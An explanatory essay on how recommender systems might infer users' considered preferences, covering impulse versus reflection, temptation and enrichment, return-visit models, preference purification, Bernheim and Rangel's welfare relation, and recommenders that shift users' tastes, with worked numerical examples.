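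Designers can look for other evidence of which situation they are in. Surveys produce too few answers to replace behavioural data, but they can show whether people were happier after longer sessions. In the model, as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and rises if q is greater than p. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish.

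Interruptions provide a third kind of evidence. A user who is still interested will carry on after a suggested break, while one who was continuing on impulse gets a chance to leave. Many departures at the break therefore suggest a high p. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, people probably watch gossip more on impulse. These inferences depend on the designer being right about how breaks and autoplay affect users.

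A service could also ask users how much time they wanted to spend and subtract this from the time they spent. In the model, the difference, which measures unwanted viewing, is p/(1 − p) items. Driving it to zero would be a mistake, because it is also zero for people who never open the app, and in the example where v = 2 + p, the user is best off with about 1.2 unwanted items per session.

When a service offers a menu instead of a feed, the model implies that a longer menu gives a careful user better films to choose from, but also makes her more likely to click on impulse. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, the chance of at least one is 27% with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the menu that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user, although they also construct an exception.

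### Temptation and enrichment

On a film service, the harder decision is often what to watch, not when to stop. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two attributes. Enrichment is the value that the user gets from consuming it, and temptation is its immediate pull. Both can differ from one user to another. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

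λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much weight she gives to enrichment when she chooses. Her options always include something outside the service. For a user with λ = 0.25, an evening might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Thriller | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
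| Studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If she would otherwise be scrolling, she will ignore a recommendation for the documentary, keep scrolling, and get 1. The thriller is less enriching, but she will watch it and get 5. If she would otherwise be studying, either film would draw her away from something better, so the service should recommend nothing, or something too dull to distract her.

On a long flight with nothing else to do, she would watch the documentary if it were the only film on offer. If the thriller were also on the menu, she would watch that instead and get 3 fewer points of enrichment. In a model without temptation, an extra suggestion can't harm her this way, because she can ignore it.

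One of the three researchers chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, as their first DVD order from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a recommender which knows everything except the user's outside option at that moment should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment. This allows for the chance that she will turn it down:

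P × enrichment of the item + (1 − P) × average enrichment of the outside options,

where P is the probability that she accepts the recommendation. (This version of the formula assumes that an outside option's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score.) The recommender can make this calculation afresh each time and has no need to plan ahead.

They compare ratings with choices to separate enrichment from temptation. They assume that people reflect more when they rate a film than when they pick one, so a rating gives more weight to enrichment. If our user's ratings give enrichment a weight of 0.75, the score behind her rating of the thriller is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.25, while its choice score is 5.75. Someone who knew both scores and both weights could solve two equations to recover an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 6.

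A real service has to estimate both the weights and the choice scores from users' ratings and the options they passed over. Anwar and colleagues also assume that the average enrichment from people's outside activities is known, perhaps from a survey. The method would fail if people rated films as impulsively as they chose them, because ratings and choices would then reflect the same mixture of enrichment and temptation. It would also wrongly attribute other influences on ratings, such as a predicted rating shown on the screen, to enrichment or temptation.

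In a simulation with 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options, the method produced more enrichment than recommenders that followed ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the outside options were tempting but poor, following clicks worked better than following ratings because it kept users away from those worse options.

A second test used data from MovieLens, but it can't show how often real viewers give in to temptation. The ratings were real, but the choices were partly invented because the data set doesn't record which films people were offered. Anwar and colleagues treated the order in which people rated films as the order in which they chose them, and used a ratings-based recommender to reconstruct the suggestions those people might have seen. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings, so any remaining mismatch between ratings and choices counts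 as temptation, even if someone watched a mediocre film because a friend had picked it. When they simulated 50 more rounds with users modeled on these estimates, their recommender again gave the most enrichment, so the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

Anwar and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman as evidence that people do behave this way. Customers of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, added highbrow films to their queues but tended to leave the DVDs unwatched while they watched other things. We would expect this pattern if people order films reflectively and then choose on impulse from the DVDs they have at home.

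### Inferring value from return visits

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective decision-maker always decides whether to open the app. A user's visits should therefore be better evidence of her considered wishes than the length of her sessions. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, who work at Meta, build a method on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024). They allow impulse to bring people back too, but assume that its effect fades sooner than that of considered wishes.

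They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A session that ended s days ago adds the following amount to the user's current rate of visits:

α<sub>1</sub>β<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−β<sub>1</sub>s</sup> + α<sub>2</sub>β<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−β<sub>2</sub>s</sup>.

The first term is the effect of impulse, and the second is the effect of the value she got from the session. The session directly triggers an average of α<sub>1</sub> extra visits through impulse and α<sub>2</sub> through value, and β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> set how quickly the two effects fade. The method requires β<sub>1</sub> to be larger than β<sub>2</sub>.

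Take β<sub>1</sub> = 4 and β<sub>2</sub> = 1, as in most of their simulations. Let an evening of gossip videos have α<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 and α<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, and an evening of skiing lessons have α<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 and α<sub>2</sub> = 0.4. Each evening triggers half an extra visit on average, but at different times:

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after gossip | Extra visits per day after skiing lessons |
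|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The two evenings led to the same number of extra visits, but the timing of those visits shows which evening had the more lasting effect. With enough data, software can estimate which features of the content produce that effect and rank items by those features.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough visits will reveal the two effects if they fade at different rates and the user has seen varied enough content. Their proof also requires that what the service shows her does not depend on when she visited before. Recommenders that keep adjusting to each user's visits may well violate this condition.

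The tests of the method used only artificial data. The method could not distinguish the two effects when they faded at the same rate, but its errors shrank as the rates diverged. Ranking items by the estimated value gave the simulated user the highest utility possible. Ranking by engagement gave her only about half as much when impulse and value differed even slightly in direction.

The test of different fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that much data. Rougher estimates need less data, but a service would probably still have to pool visits from users who seem alike, an option Agarwal and colleagues mention.

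Habit is a harder problem, because someone might open an app every morning for years without getting anything from it, and the method would count that lasting effect as value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals, and they do not model long-term addiction. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, citing evidence that people tend to stay with services that benefit them. The method can also undervalue content that solves a problem for good, such as a video on fixing a dripping tap, because it gives the viewer no reason to come back.

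### Steering a recommender by refusing

A user who knows her own weaknesses might try to train the recommender by refusing what tempts her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In his model, the user decides reflectively whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long she stays with it. The recommender tries to maximise the time she spends, and it infers what kind of user she is from the items she starts or refuses.

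One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Suppose she listens for 10 minutes each time she starts the singer's songs, and for 6 minutes when she gets calm music. For calm music to bring the recommender more listening time, she has to accept the singer less than 60% of the time. Each time she refuses, she misses whatever she would have got from the singer's songs.

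Whether she has to pay this cost depends on other users. If enough of them also want calm music, the recommender will play it by default. If most want the singer, it will start with the singer, and she has to show that she is different. Let calm music be worth 5 to her and the singer 4. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 4 every round. If she refuses, she gets nothing this round and 5 in every later one. Let γ be the weight she gives each round relative to the one before it. Refusing is then worthwhile if

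5γ/(1 − γ) > 4/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds that she takes into account. With r(b) for the value of the calm music and r(a) for the value of the singer, her horizon must be longer than

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

or 5 rounds in this case. If the singer were worth 4.5 to her, she would need a horizon of more than 10 rounds, because she would gain less from each later round and give up more now. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time. Her log then looks like that of a devoted fan, and she loses out for as long as she uses the service.

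A signal that takes a little effort to send makes steering easier. Suppose the service adds a "not what I want" button, and the effort of pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.1. She can use the button to identify herself and still accept the singer almost 60% of the time. The first round then gives her about 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.3 instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 rounds to 2.7.

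Shirali's results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the recommender correctly interprets their strategies. But a designer who sees a user refuse an item can't tell whether the user is resisting a temptation or is wrong about her own taste.

### Should the reflective self have the final say?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without arguing for it at length, that the user's "actual" preferences are those of the reflective decision-maker. Their numbers depend on this assumption. In their model, an item that the user watches on impulse after her reflective interest has ended is worth nothing, even if it makes her laugh.

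If we count her enjoyment of each such item as worth 0.5, a session with p = 0.8 is worth 3 instead of 1. If her enjoyment is worth as much as her outside option, the extra items do her no harm. When p = 5/6 and enjoyment counts for 0.5, her visits are worth 2.5 on average, but the reflective decision-maker still values them at zero and is about to quit. Whether quitting would be good for her depends on which of these valuations is right.

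One reason to side with reflection is that it takes more into account. On reflection, a user considers the rest of her evening and what else she could do with it, while on impulse she responds to a single item. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. People seem less likely to choose something they will regret under these conditions. The paper notes that many people deplore the angry tone of online debate and still engage with posts that provoke outrage.

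People disown some of their desires. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes an example from Schuster and Lazar (2024), in which someone keeps clicking on headlines about how a 1990s celebrity looks now but would prefer not to be susceptible to them. A recommender that supplies more of these headlines satisfies a desire she wishes she didn't have. *Recommended Selves* argues that behaviour can't reveal such second-order preferences, so a recommender can hardly respect them without asking users what they are.

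*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) similarly argues that learning which changes in taste users want would respect their autonomy. People sometimes welcome a recommender's influence, as when someone hopes to acquire a taste for jazz, and a rule against changing users' preferences would frustrate that wish.

Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic, arguing that any designer has to choose which of the user's selves to serve. They suggest offering new users a choice between their system and an engagement-based one, and they predict that everyone would choose theirs because the reflective self would be making the choice. But if that is why everyone would choose it, the choice can't show that designers should serve the reflective self, and the same person might choose differently late at night, halfway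 through a thriller.

People's considered wishes can also be aspirational. Adding a documentary to a watchlist takes much less time than watching it, so a list can fill with films that someone likes the idea of having seen. Aspiration explains the unwatched copy of *Lawrence of Arabia* as well as temptation does. The flight doesn't settle which explanation is right, because there was little else to do on board and the anecdote leaves out whether the researcher enjoyed the film.

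A considered wish may also come from other people. Suppose a user's friends look down on thrillers. She may sincerely say that she wants to watch fewer of them, although she has never regretted watching one. A recommender that acted on her wish would make her evenings duller to meet her friends' standards.

Coming from others doesn't discredit a wish, however. People learn many of their tastes from friends and family, and advertising and recommenders can shape their impulses too. It matters more whether she keeps the wish after noticing where it came from and experiencing the results of acting on it. If she has watched several films of each kind, is glad about the documentaries and still regrets the thrillers the next morning, there is good reason to defer to her wish. The case is much weaker if the documentaries bore her and she never regrets a thriller.

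Boredom doesn't settle whether a user values what she watched. She may watch a documentary about a war because she thinks she ought to know what happened, and she may value having watched it without enjoying it. The same difficulty arises in experiments that rank posts by users' stated ideals, since people can be pleased with a feed for reasons other than enjoyment.

Some apparent conflicts arise because a user's preferences vary with context, and these don't require deciding which preference is the true one. A person may want calm music at work and her favourite singer in the evening. A recommender that treated her work preference as her true one would serve her badly after work.

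*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) concedes that it is easier to criticise engagement than to find a good replacement for it. The paper proposes letting users choose between several methods of inferring their preferences, each based on a different definition of a true preference. Designers would not have to impose one definition on everyone, but they would still have to decide when to ask users to choose. They could ask on several occasions, including the morning after a documentary and the morning after a thriller, and rely on the answer if it stays the same. If the answer depends on when they ask, asking more often will not tell them which answer to follow.

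## Is there a true ranking behind choices that vary with framing and exposure?

Asking a user the same question repeatedly doesn't help a designer if the user gives one answer at night and another the next morning. Choices also vary with the order of a list, a predicted rating on the screen, and what the user has watched before. The designer can look for a true ranking behind these choices. Another option is to do without one by accepting only the comparisons on which all the choices agree, treating choices as evidence of something else, or giving up the aim of satisfying preferences.

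In a test of the endowment effect by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), students who owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had workers choose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, even for the same delivery time. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that such results don't show which answer is right. The mug experiment, for example, doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

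### Removing the errors

Preference purification is the attempt to work out what a person would have preferred if she had made no errors of reasoning. Its best-known advocates are the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. Their example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing people. Sunstein and Thaler want her to make customers better off by their own judgement, which in effect means by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

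The method is convincing when there is little doubt about the error. Some energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and households confused by the tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. We can call this a mistake without a theory of how the mind works, because the tariffs can be ranked by price.

Economists have also tried to remove errors statistically. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to earlier survey questions. They propose fitting a model that includes known biases, setting the biases to zero, and letting the doctor act on what remains. Suppose the answers imply that the patient gives losses twice the weight of gains. She would refuse an even chance of gaining 15 points of health or losing 10, because

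0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −2.5.

With equal weights on gains and losses, the gamble is worth +2.5, so the doctor accepts it for her. This is right only if her extra weight on losses is a mistake. If she minds losing health more than she enjoys gaining it, the doctor has overruled her preference.

Designers can treat list order in the same way. Suppose a user picks the thriller over the documentary 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) when the thriller is on top, and 60% of the time (1.5 to 1) when the documentary is. If the top position multiplies a film's odds by a fixed amount, that amount is √(4/1.5), or about 1.6. Without that boost, her odds of picking the thriller would be √(4 × 1.5), or about 2.4 to 1. This seems a reasonable estimate of her preference, since she picks the thriller more often in both orders.

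Suppose another user picks whichever film is on top 75% of the time. Her odds of choosing a given film are 3 to 1 when it is on top and 1 to 3 when it is not, so the same calculation gives even odds without the effect of position. The result would be the same whether she liked the films equally or had no ranking of them at all, though a designer would conclude that she likes them equally. A small improvement to one film could help distinguish these cases. If she likes the films equally, a sharper picture on one should be enough to make her prefer it, but it may not be enough if she has no ranking.

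### The inner rational agent

Purification can guide the cafeteria director only if a customer without reasoning errors would choose the same food wherever it was placed on the counter. Infante and colleagues test this assumption with a thought experiment. Joe is an ordinary customer who takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but perfect self-control and unlimited attention, information and intelligence, so he knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him.

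SuperReasoner still has to weigh the pleasure of cake against the health benefit of fruit, and more intelligence helps only if there is a correct way to do this. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there always is. If there isn't, he has no ranking of cake and fruit, but he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front of the counter and breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it. His choices may therefore depend on how the counter is arranged, just as Joe's do, and removing Joe's errors would not give the director a ranking to follow.

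A defender could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. But the director wanted to know what Joe prefers, and she can't learn that from an arbitrary ranking by an imaginary person.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this model, the agent has consistent preferences, but hunger, habit and inattention stop it from acting on them. Psychologists have studied the supposed shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the agent would arrive at its preferences. Dividing the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't explain this either. If the reflective system evolved later, to help with problems the automatic one couldn't solve, we have no reason to expect it to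 produce a complete ranking by itself.

Proponents usually reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases this reply on a distinction between procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, and structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be the preference a person would have if her attitudes fitted together, however she actually reasons. Similarly, we can point out that someone's beliefs contradict each other without assuming that a second, consistent believer lives inside her.

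This answers the complaint about psychology, but the mugs remain a difficulty. A student could become consistent by lowering the selling price to $3.12, raising the other valuation to $7.12, or settling on any figure in between, and consistency alone gives no reason to choose one over another. Purification works best where something else limits the ways to make choices consistent, as prices do for electricity tariffs.

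When nothing settles how a user ranks the options, a designer can avoid inventing a ranking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest representing incomplete preferences with a range or several separate values for each option, instead of one number. Suppose a documentary is worth between 3 and 5 to a user, a thriller between 2 and 6, and a comedy between 0 and 1. A recommender can drop the comedy, but it has no basis for ranking the other two.

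Even when a preference doesn't exist beforehand, people can construct it well or badly. *Recommended Selves* describes an unhappy lawyer who starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. The question helped create the wish, but whether painting would suit her depends on her existing temperament. Similarly, a user who has never ranked documentaries against thrillers may still have an attention span, a sense of humour and a need for sleep, and some rankings would suit these better than others.

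### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare from choices alone, without assuming a true ranking behind them. They describe each choice by the set of options and the frame, which they call an ancillary condition. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame that counts for judging welfare. They write this as x P* y and treat x as better for the person. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, they don't judge either to be better.

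Consider three items, X, Y and Z. When a user plans her evening she ranks them X, Y, Z. Once she is using the service she ranks them Y, Z, X, and afterwards Y, X, Z. On each occasion she would choose the highest-ranked item on offer:

| Occasion | Ranking | X or Y? | X or Z? | Y or Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | X, Y, Z | X | X | Y |
| During use | Y, Z, X | Y | Z | Y |
| Afterwards | Y, X, Z | Y | X | Y |
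| Verdict | | None | None | Y is better |

The user's choices support only one ranking, Y above Z. A recommender should therefore not offer Z in place of Y, but it can offer either X or Y when all three are available. If Y leaves the catalogue, the recommender cannot use those choices to decide between X and Z.

The user ranks Y above X and X above Z on most occasions, so a vote across occasions would produce a full ranking. But the result depends on how we divide up the occasions. If we split "planning" into planning in the morning, at lunch and in the afternoon, X beats Y by three votes to two. Requiring unanimity avoids this problem, because splitting one occasion into several with the same ranking changes nothing.

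Bernheim and Rangel's relation also never forms a cycle. Suppose X were better than Y, Y better than Z and Z better than X. A person offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because under this relation an option is never chosen when a better one is available. But she has to choose something, and her choice breaks the cycle. For example, she might pick a documentary over a thriller, the thriller over a comedy and the comedy over the documentary. If she then picks the documentary from all three, the comedy is no longer better than the documentary, since she has chosen each with the other available. The argument requires a choice that counts, or at least a reliable prediction of one, from every finite set of options.

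Another attraction is that if a person ever makes a choice that counts, the relation ranks no other option in that set as unambiguously better than the one chosen. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any judgement that follows from another relation with this property also follows from theirs. Someone who wants more guidance must ignore some of the choices or be willing to call one of them wrong.

When an option is valued in money, the method gives a range. Someone who behaved like both groups of students would value a mug at $7.12 when selling it and at $3.12 when choosing between it and cash. The mug is better for her than $3, and $8 is better for her than the mug, but her choices don't show whether the mug is better than $5. The range narrows as the effect of framing shrinks, and if framing has no effect, the method gives the same answer as ordinary revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel prove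 a general version of this result, which supports the common view that small inconsistencies do little harm to standard welfare analysis.

They call an inconsistency small when the chosen option is always close to the one a consistent person would choose. Rare but large slips don't qualify, and behavioural logs contain many of them. Suppose a user picks Y over Z 99% of the time and otherwise taps Z by accident. The chance that 200 choices include no such slip is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the rule, applied literally to her log, would probably fail to rank Y and Z. A service would first have to separate slips from real choices, which requires some of the judgement about errors that the method was meant to avoid.

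### Who decides which frames count?

Someone has to decide what is a frame and what is part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel propose imagining that another person chooses on the user's behalf. A car's colour means the same to the person receiving it whoever chooses, but the time at which she would have chosen no longer applies when someone else does. On a film service, the friends watching with the user would still be there if the software picked the film, so they are part of the option. The film's position in the list would no longer matter, so it is a frame.

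We then have to decide whose influence on the verdict to remove. In the example, the answer depends heavily on which occasions count:

| Occasions that count | What survives |
|---|---|
| All three | Y above Z |
| Planning and during use | Y above Z |
| Planning and afterwards | X above Z, Y above Z |
| During use and afterwards | Y above X, Y above Z |
| Planning only | X above Y above Z |
| During use only | Y above Z above X |

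A company that profits from use could ignore the planning occasion and recommend Y over X. A reformer who distrusts impulse could count only the planning occasion and recommend X. Both could say they were respecting the user's choices. The ranking the user gives afterwards counts as a choice only if it is about a similar evening in the future, because nobody can choose what to have watched last night.

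Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice based on evidence that the person misunderstood what was on offer, rather than on a view about which self is wiser. The misunderstanding could come from a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. For example, an American visitor to Britain looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. The visitor didn't choose an accident over a safe crossing. In another example, someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, and it turns out that the room was dark. They call a choice a mistake if it is excluded for such a reason and the person's other choices contradict it.

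This standard would settle some cases on a streaming service. If a user never scrolled down to the documentary, she didn't know it was an option, so her choice of the thriller shouldn't count against it. If a short test shows that she misread the price of a rental, that purchase shouldn't count either. But a tired user who knows all three films and starts the thriller anyway has misunderstood nothing, unless tiredness made her misjudge how the film would affect her. Her choice still counts, so the standard doesn't resolve the conflict between what she chose and what she had planned.

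Users can't settle the conflict by choosing which of their choices should count because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, that would be one more choice. A user who decides on Sunday that her Sunday plans should outrank her Friday impulses is as far from Friday as she was when she made the plans. Adding her decision to the record can't increase the number of unambiguous comparisons and may reduce it. We could give that decision special authority, but she might decide differently about its authority on Friday, and choosing between those two decisions would raise the same problem.

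One proposal is to mark doubtful situations as provisionally suspect and check how the rankings change when choices made in them are excluded. A service could publish both results. If Y ranks above Z either way, nobody needs to settle which choices should count before acting on that ranking. If X ranks above Y only when evening choices are excluded, readers can see that the recommendation depends on this exclusion and ask whether the company benefits from it.

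Infante and colleagues see excluding suspect choices as a form of purification. The criticism is fair, although excluding a choice because someone was uninformed requires much less theory than reconstructing what a perfect reasoner would want. Excluding choices also leaves many comparisons unresolved, which Bernheim and Rangel accept. They give an example where leaving the question unresolved seems right. Someone picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour, or over taking nothing, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. Taking nothing might be best because they choose it from the full range, or strawberry might be best because it wins every simpler comparison.

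### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman, a philosopher of economics, rejects the idea that satisfying preferences is what makes a person well off. On his definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x higher after considering everything she thinks bears on their value. Much of what she considers may have nothing to do with her own welfare. A parent may rightly prefer a cartoon to a thriller because her child wants to watch it, although she would enjoy the thriller more.

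Preferences can still be good evidence of welfare, because people usually care about their own lives and know a lot about them. According to Hausman, we should rely on them as evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Distortions include inertia, inattention, short-sightedness, conformity and addiction. Autoplay relies on inertia, and items at the top of a list benefit from inattention, so many choices on a streaming service may be poor evidence of welfare.

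Evidence can be weak without being worthless, which gives designers a way to use conflicting choices. Suppose we know that the user's rankings of any two items match her welfare 70% of the time when she is planning, 60% during use and 80% afterwards, and that her errors on the three occasions are independent. If we start with even odds that Y is better for her than X, planning favours X and the other two occasions favour Y, so the odds become

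3/7 × 6/4 × 8/2 ≈ 2.6 to 1,

which is a probability of about 72%. In the same way, X is better than Z with a probability of about 86%. The likely order is therefore Y, X, Z, although Bernheim and Rangel's method gives only "Y above Z".

The extra verdicts depend on the 70%, 60% and 80% figures. To measure how often a choice matches welfare, we need a separate measure of welfare, and self-reported happiness has similar faults. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that people judging their satisfaction with life give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. A morning survey may therefore make a late film look worse if it asks about sleep than if it asks about fun. The errors may also be correlated, since a user who wants to seem cultured may favour documentaries both when she plans and when she looks back.

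*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes the opposing view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying her informed preferences. The disagreement matters most for users who have no ranking. If the paper is right and a user's informed preferences don't rank the documentary against the thriller, neither film is better for her. On Hausman's view, the documentary may still be better for her, and a designer could look for evidence of this in her mood or sleep. His view gives designers something to estimate even in case four, but it also lets them claim to know what is good for users without support from the users' own preferences.

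Hausman nonetheless recommends purifying preferences before using them as evidence, so Infante and colleagues include him in their criticism. After he replied, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had described. His position is easier to defend than the cafeteria director's in one respect, because someone who treats preferences as evidence can discard bad evidence without claiming to know what the person would have preferred instead.

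### Valuing opportunity

Thoma (2020) asks how welfare economics can keep its anti-paternalist ideal when people's choices don't fit a single ranking. Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of purification, keeps the ideal without relying on a single ranking. He proposes that economists value people's opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. In the simplest form of this opportunity criterion, one set of options is better than another if it contains everything in the other and something more.

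Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, says Sugden's larger aim is to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the basis of normative economics. A utilitarian economist typically advises a planner who wants to raise people's welfare, while a contractarian advises the people themselves and recommends arrangements that each of them has reason to accept. Most people can see a reason to want more options, even if they can't predict which ones they will use.

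This idea is appealing when a user ranks X, Y and Z differently on different occasions. A service that offers all three lets her have X when she wants X and Y when she wants Y, without anyone having to decide which occasion reveals her true preference. Her changes of mind aren't mistakes, so the service doesn't need to correct them.

The simple criterion is of little use for comparing recommenders, though, because they mostly decide the order of a catalogue and not its contents. Two services with the same films offer the same opportunities by this test, even if one puts the documentary on the first screen and the other on the four-hundredth. We could count only the films a user can find with reasonable effort. But if she looks at 20 films, each recommender shows her a different 20, and the criterion can't rank the two services because neither set contains the other.

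Sugden's approach works better for the controls around the list. A search box, an off switch for autoplay and a choice of ways to order the films all let users do more without taking anything away, so the approach supports offering these controls even when nobody knows the users' rankings.

The simple criterion fits less well with users who want fewer options. If someone asks the service to lock itself at midnight, she has less to choose from at one in the morning, so by that criterion the lock makes her worse off at that moment. But being able to set the lock gave her an extra opportunity the previous afternoon. The criterion provides no way to weigh the later loss against the earlier gain.

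### When recommendations change tastes

Recommendations can change what a user likes as well as how her choices are framed. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a user whose taste for each item depends on the share of her past choices that went to it. In each round she sees a menu and picks each item on it with probability proportional to her current taste for it.

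Suppose there are three genres, and a user's score for each is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of her viewing history. She chooses between genres with probability proportional to their scores. If she has watched all three equally, she is equally likely to pick a thriller or a documentary from a menu of the two. If 80% of her history is thrillers and 10% is documentaries, the scores are 0.84 and 0.28, and she picks the thriller 75% of the time. Her choices then add more thrillers to her history. An observer who met her at this stage might think her taste for thrillers explains her history, when much of that taste came from what she had already watched.

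Agarwal and Brown prove that a recommender in this position can't always match the best policy, even with exact information about how the user's tastes respond to what she consumes. Some policies yield high rewards later only if the recommender commits to them early, and the commitment may be irreversible. Their algorithm avoids this problem by keeping the user's history varied. It first estimates how her tastes respond while she consumes a nearly even mix, then optimizes for reward subject to a minimum level of variety. The reward goes to the platform, for example as advertising revenue, and the model doesn't include the user's welfare, so variety protects her only from the narrowest histories.

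Maximising clicks over a long period can reward a recommender for changing users' tastes, even if no designer intended it. Suppose a service shows one video an evening. The user clicks on 50% of documentaries and 30% of gossip videos, but after 20 evenings of gossip she would click on 90% of gossip videos. A system that maximises tonight's clicks shows a documentary. A system that maximises clicks over 100 evenings shows gossip, because gossip brings 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.9 = 78 expected clicks and documentaries bring 50.

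Some researchers have proposed making recommenders short-sighted to remove this incentive. Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, object that short-sighted systems also change tastes. If the user had clicked on 51% of gossip videos from the start, a system that considered only the current evening would have shown her gossip every night, with the same effect.

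Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it, using a model of users trained on past interactions. To judge which changes are unwanted, they define a set of policies believed to be safe and train the recommender to stay close to that set. They report that recommenders trained this way avoid manipulative behaviour, such as making users more predictable, and still generate engagement.

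In a simplified version, the recommender maximises engagement minus a penalty for moving tastes away from what they would be under a reference policy. Suppose 55% of the user's interest would go to gossip under the reference policy. Policy A produces engagement of 10 and moves that share to 90%, while policy B produces 8 and moves it to 60%. With a penalty of 0.05 per percentage point, A scores 10 − 1.75 = 8.25 and B scores 8 − 0.25 = 7.75. With a penalty of 0.1, A scores 6.5 and B scores 7.5. Which policy scores higher therefore depends on the designer's choice of penalty, and also on the choice of reference policy.

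Ashton and Franklin explain that a later version of this work treats a change as natural if it would have followed from recommending items at random. This definition is practical because a designer can simulate random recommendations. But a random selection reflects the catalogue. If 90% of a service's videos are gossip, a drift towards gossip would count as natural, and a recommender that introduced users to documentaries would be penalised.

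The predictions also depend on distinguishing a change in a user's taste from the discovery of a taste she already had, although a log may look the same in both cases. Suppose a user clicks on more documentaries after watching ten of them. If she was discovering an existing taste, penalizing the apparent change would keep her from learning that she had it.

### Earlier tastes or later ones?

Even if we could perfectly forecast how a user's tastes will change, we wouldn't know whether the change was good for her. Suppose service A shows her thrillers and doesn't change her tastes. Service B shows her slow documentaries, and after 20 evenings she comes to love them. With her earlier tastes, an evening of thrillers is worth 6 to her and an evening of documentaries 3. With the tastes she would acquire from B, thrillers are worth 4 and documentaries 8.

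| Standard | Service A | Service B | Better service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier tastes, per evening | 6 | 3 | A |
| Her later tastes, per evening | 4 | 8 | B |
| Both sets of tastes must agree | | | No verdict |
| The tastes she has at the time, over 100 evenings | 600 | 20 × 3 + 80 × 8 = 700 | B |

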